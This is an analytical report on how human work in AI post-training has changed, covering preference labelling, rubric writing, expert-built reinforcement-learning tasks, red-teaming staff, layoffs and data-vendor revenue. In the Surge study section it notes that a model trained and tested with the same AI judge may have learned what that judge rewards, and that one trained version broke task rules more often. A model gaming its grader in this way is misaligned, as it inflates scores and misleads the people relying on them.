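People probably gave most of the preference labels for Llama 3 in July 2024. GPT-4o labelled 93 per cent of Tülu 3's pairs a few months later, people checked less than 2 per cent of Skywork's pairs in 2025, and Motif Technologies' 2026 overview of its post-training mentions no preference pairs. This apparent steep decline may reflect the four developers' different budgets and aims, and none of the reports shows a developer replacing its own annotators with models.

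The average published share of human-labelled pairs can fall simply because different developers report it. Suppose people always label 80 per cent of one developer's pairs and 10 per cent of another's. If both publish their shares one year and only the second does the next, the average drops from 45 to 10 per cent. OpenAI described its labellers' work in detail for InstructGPT in 2022 but gave no such account for GPT-6 Astra in 2026.

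A series from a single developer avoids this problem. It can show whether the same company bought more labels, hired different people or used the labels for a new purpose. Between Nemotron-4 and Nemotron 3 Nano, Nvidia used more human labels while the human share fell, so a falling share does not mean people do less. The series doesn't show why the mix changed, because Nano was also a different kind of model and programs could check far more of its training. In 2026, Nvidia did not report the size of its newest human data, so the series ends there for now.

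The series from Google and Anthropic consist only of wording, which suggests that the role has survived but not how large it is.

### Teaching and checking an AI judge

Some human labels are now used to train AI judges. For *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected about 109,000 preference pairs from four existing datasets, including HelpSteer3. A large Qwen model evaluated each pair by listing criteria, then giving a verdict on each criterion and an overall verdict. Chen and colleagues kept an evaluation for training the new judge only if its overall verdict matched the pair's existing label, which in HelpSteer3 came from human annotators.

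They used 20,000 of these evaluations to train a GenRM and another 10,000 to train a separate checker, which is given one criterion at a time, without the overall verdict. In reinforcement learning, the GenRM earned one point for matching the dataset's label and up to one more for the share of its criteria on which its verdict matched the checker's. For example, matching on four of five criteria earned 0.8.

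Human feedback also served as test data. For HelpSteer3's validation set, a second Qwen model turned the annotators' written feedback into reference evaluations. When Chen and colleagues rewarded the GenRM only for its overall verdict, its accuracy on overall verdicts rose from 72.8 to 74.9 per cent, but its accuracy on the individual criteria used to justify them fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. Their full method raised the two figures to 76.7 and 65.8 per cent. A test of overall verdicts alone would have missed the decline on individual criteria, though the reference evaluations depend on how well the second model interpreted the feedback.

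Nvidia, Banerjee and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues all used the same set of human labels, HelpSteer3. Because labels can be reused, the number that developers buy in a year understates how much training relies on them.

### Writing prompts, criteria and answers

Lambert writes that, apart from labeling preferences, people who produce post-training data now mainly write prompts, which determine the topics a model trains on, or work on tasks at the limit of what models can do.

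*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), an October 2026 feature from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), describes this work from a worker's side. Katya, a pseudonym, had worked in content marketing until AI automated much of it. Mercor, a company that sells training data to AI developers, hired her for a project on which several hundred people wrote questions that a chatbot user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. Managers did not tell Katya whose model she was helping to train. Mercor paused the project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later.

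A preference label settles one comparison between two answers, while a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, can be used to grade every answer a model writes to a given prompt. If training produces 16 answers to a prompt on ten occasions, one rubric determines 160 grades, but a count of human verdicts would be zero.

Models also write rubrics, so "rubric-graded" does not imply that a person wrote the rubric. *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, treats the cost of generating rubrics for each prompt as a cost of synthetic data. In one of its examples, a model receives a science question and a reference answer and must write 7 to 20 criteria, with weights of 1 to 5 for good features and −1 or −2 for common mistakes.

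### Training on expert-built tasks

Surge AI, which also sells training data, tested in November 2026 what a model gains from expert-built tasks. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) trained an open Nvidia model with 120 billion parameters separately on each of five Surge datasets, using reinforcement learning and no SFT. Surge supplied all the training data and employs both researchers, so it has an interest in the result.

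| Dataset | What a task contains | What graded the answers in training |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | A real code repository and an expert's request for a change | Hidden tests, all of which had to pass |
| Complex constraints | One request and an expert's list of yes-or-no criteria | GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model |
| Tool use | A job in a simulated company, with a list of what must happen and what must not change | GPT-6.1 Sol |
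| Charts | A professional chart, a question and an expert's answer | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Documents | A PDF, a question and an expert's criteria with the expected values | GPT-6.1 Sol |

Nobody compared two answers at any point, so the training used no preference labels. For the constraints and documents, the reward was

(c + 0.5a) / 1.5

where c is the share of criteria that the answer meets and a is 1 if it meets all of them and 0 otherwise. An answer that meets nine criteria out of ten scores 0.6, and one that meets all ten scores 1. Meeting the last criterion adds 0.4, six times as much as each of the others, so the model gains most from finishing the job.

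Mehta and Chen then compared each trained version with the original model on 12 tests.

| Test | Dataset used for training | Before | After | Who built the test | What marked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro V2 | Software | 86.9% | 92.1% | Others | Programs |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Software | 63.9% | 70.3% | Others | Programs |
| DeepSWE | Software | 27.9% | 32.6% | Others | Programs |
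| IFBench | Constraints | 72.3% | 76.8% | Others | Programs |
| MultiChallenge | Constraints | 58.3% | 66.6% | Others | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| AdvancedIF | Constraints | 50.6% | 58.3% | Meta, with Surge's experts | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| ComplexConstraints | Constraints | 27.3% | 35.5% | Surge | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| AutomationBench | Tool use | 14.8% | 27.5% | Others | Programs |
| HANDBOOK.md | Tool use | 54.8% | 67.6% | Surge | GPT-6.1 Sol |
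| ChartMuseum | Charts | 79.4% | 85.8% | Others | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Chartography | Charts | 39.4% | 50.6% | Surge | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| GDP.pdf | Documents | 10.4% | 24.2% | Surge | GPT-6.1 Sol |

The gains range from 4.5 to 13.8 points. The DeepSWE gain could be zero, since its 95 per cent interval runs from −0.7 to 9.8 points. For GDP.pdf and Chartography, training used the same judge and judging prompt as the test, so the model may partly have learned what that judge rewards. This can't explain all the gains, because the score also rose by 12.7 points on AutomationBench, a benchmark built by another group and graded by programs.

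One AutomationBench task was to send account statements to clients under the company's standard policy. The original model never opened the inbox, where a message set a minimum balance, and it sent a statement to a client below the minimum. The version with tool-use training read the message first and sent only the correct statement. During training, breaking a rule had cut the reward to zero or less, so looking for the rules helped the model earn reward.

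Some gains did not carry over. The software version scored 72.8 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, another coding test, down from 73.3 per cent. Chart training added only 0.2 points on Chartography when the model could not run code or enlarge the chart. The version with document training did better on AutomationBench overall but broke at least one rule on 40.0 per cent of the tasks, up from 34.7 per cent.

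Mehta and Chen do not report the datasets' size or compare them with model-written tasks. The study therefore shows that a strong open model can learn from expert-built tasks, but not that it needs experts or what each point of improvement cost. Experts' criteria can also be wrong. After models audited GDP.pdf, Mehta and Chen removed 49 criteria as broken and regraded 27 with clearer instructions, which raised the measured gain from 13.8 to 18.6 points.

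### Specialists, users, attackers and examiners

Mercor's contractors include doctors and lawyers who assess models' answers, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese article relaying The Information's report on Mercor's finances. Mercor claims that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, but that figure covers every profession and doesn't show how many medical or legal answers anyone reviewed. The effect of training is easier to measure in work close to medicine. Tool-use training raised the score on HANDBOOK.md's 15 medical billing tasks from 59.2 to 67.1 per cent. Chart training raised the score on Chartography's 11 healthcare charts from 42.7 to 49.1 per cent, but the sample is too small to rule out the possibility that training had no effect. Neither test involves a doctor reviewing clinical advice.

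Users also judge outputs. Lambert writes that the image generator Midjourney offers several pictures for each request, and that image companies use people's selections for RLHF. For text, the largest published vote count in the studies above is the 155,577 Arena votes that Driss and colleagues used. Paid workers may instead judge users' conversations. In her next job for Mercor, Katya scored users' chats on how well the chatbot had followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable. Many of the users seemed to be practising their English in Malaysia and Vietnam.

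Companies pay people to test a model's safety by trying to make it misbehave (red-teaming) and by judging its replies. Anthropic still hires workers for both. The clearest count is an old one, from the 2022 dataset behind Banerjee and colleagues' cost estimate, which contains roughly 45,000 red-teaming attempts by crowd workers. Models now do some of this work too, as OpenAI's attacker models did for Astra.

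In final evaluation, people increasingly write the test and leave the marking to models or programs. Surge's experts wrote the prompts and rubrics for AdvancedIF's 1,645 items, and Mehta and Chen had Claude Opus 5.5 mark the answers. Programs marked five of the 12 tests in their study, and language models marked the other seven. Nvidia, by contrast, had human annotators compare answers for Nemotron-4 in 2024. According to Lambert, models make scoring cheap, but people still have to create the benchmarks and establish the correct answers.

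### Layoffs, hiring and revenue

More than 200 contractors who rated, rewrote and tested answers from Google's AI products lost their jobs in August 2025 (Goreja, 2025, in Business Standard, citing WIRED). Some feared they had trained the systems that replaced them. Since 2023, Google had been building a team of "super raters", people with advanced degrees or professional backgrounds such as teaching. The cuts may have affected some of these specialists as well as generalists.

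The clearest case of replacing generalists with specialists is Elon Musk's xAI. In September 2025, it cut about 500 generalist "AI tutors" from a team of 1,500, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off 500 Employees Tasked With Training Grok*, which relayed a Business Insider report. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025) reported that the company promised to increase its specialist tutors tenfold, in fields such as medicine and finance, and listed pay of $45 to $100 an hour for tutors. It is unclear how far that expansion went. *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure* (Miller, 2026) reports a freeze less than a year later, but the source is weak and the report is unconfirmed.

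Layoffs can also have nothing to do with automation. In April 2026, the outsourcing firm Sama announced that it would cut more than 1,000 jobs in Nairobi after Meta ended its contract. Workers interviewed for *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) said the cause was a Swedish newspaper's investigation into private footage captured by Meta's smart glasses. The article also cites SOMO, a Dutch research centre, which counted almost 500 companies that collect or label data for AI. Workers who lose a contract with one company may find similar work at another, so layoffs at a single firm are a poor measure of total demand.

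Data vendors have grown quickly. The figures for Handshake and Micro1 come from Inc. Russia, which repeats TechCrunch's reporting, and those for Innodata come from International Business Times Australia's *Innodata (INOD) Stock Surges 25% on Massive AI Data Wins* (2026).

| Vendor | Revenue in 2026 | What to bear in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $614 million in the first half | About two-thirds goes to contractors |
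| Handshake | Over $1 billion a year at its current rate | Includes contractors' pay |
| Micro1 | $500 million a year at its current rate, up from $100 million eight months earlier | $150–200 million after contractors' pay |
| Innodata | $90.1 million in the first quarter, up 54 per cent | Also sells synthetic data |

Innodata is publicly traded and must publish its accounts, whereas the other figures come from a leaked document or from sources close to the companies. Foundation model developers paid Mercor nearly $560 million in six months, about 91 per cent of its revenue. Some of that money went to evaluation and to tasks without preference labels, so it can't be converted into a number of preference judgments.

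As a rough estimate, two-thirds of $614 million divided among 30,000 people over 26 weeks is about $525 a week each. At $45 an hour, the starting rate in the advertisement that led Katya to Mercor, this would pay for less than 12 hours. If Mercor's headcount is right, many of its professionals probably work part-time or on short projects.

Vendors have a reason to present the need for human raters as permanent. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), Mercor's chief executive, Foody, claims that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models improve. He published this on the day Mercor announced $750 million in new funding at a $20 billion valuation, about twice that of a year earlier according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). Investors evidently expect demand to last, but that doesn't show how developers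 train their models.

### Three readings

The case that human labelling is disappearing is strong for writing ordinary answers and much weaker for judging them. The main argument is price. Lambert puts a human preference label at $1 or more, sometimes above $10 for a prompt, and an AI label at less than a cent. Models also keep getting better at judging, while human labour costs about the same. In SFT, he writes, synthetic data has "largely won", except for some of the hardest reasoning problems. But he describes the evidence on preference data as mixed and expects that AI feedback will never fully replace people. The layoffs at Google and xAI fit the view that human labelling is disappearing, but vendors' revenue rose while labellers were losing their jobs.

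Another reading is that human work has moved from judging responses to writing criteria and designing tasks. According to 凤凰网, a program can test whether code runs, but nothing comparable can test a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to define good work in writing. Surge's datasets are examples of the result. In July 2026, Mercor also bought Deeptune, which designs simulated environments for reinforcement learning. This reading has the most detailed evidence of what people now do, although much of it comes from companies that sell the work. There is less evidence that people have stopped judging responses. Katya moved the other way, from writing criteria to scoring chats, and no developer has published figures showing that its spending has shifted from judgments to criteria and tasks.

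The last reading is that the leading developers still buy many human preferences and rarely disclose it. Lambert writes that they treat such data as a "competitive moat", an advantage that rivals can't easily copy, which would give them a reason for secrecy. Anthropic confirms that its workers select preferences, and Interconnects estimated that Meta spent at least $10 million on preference data for Llama 3.1. Some large developers probably still buy these labels, but the claim that they buy many is a guess, because Lambert gives no quantities and the estimate for Meta dates from 2024 and rests partly on rumours.
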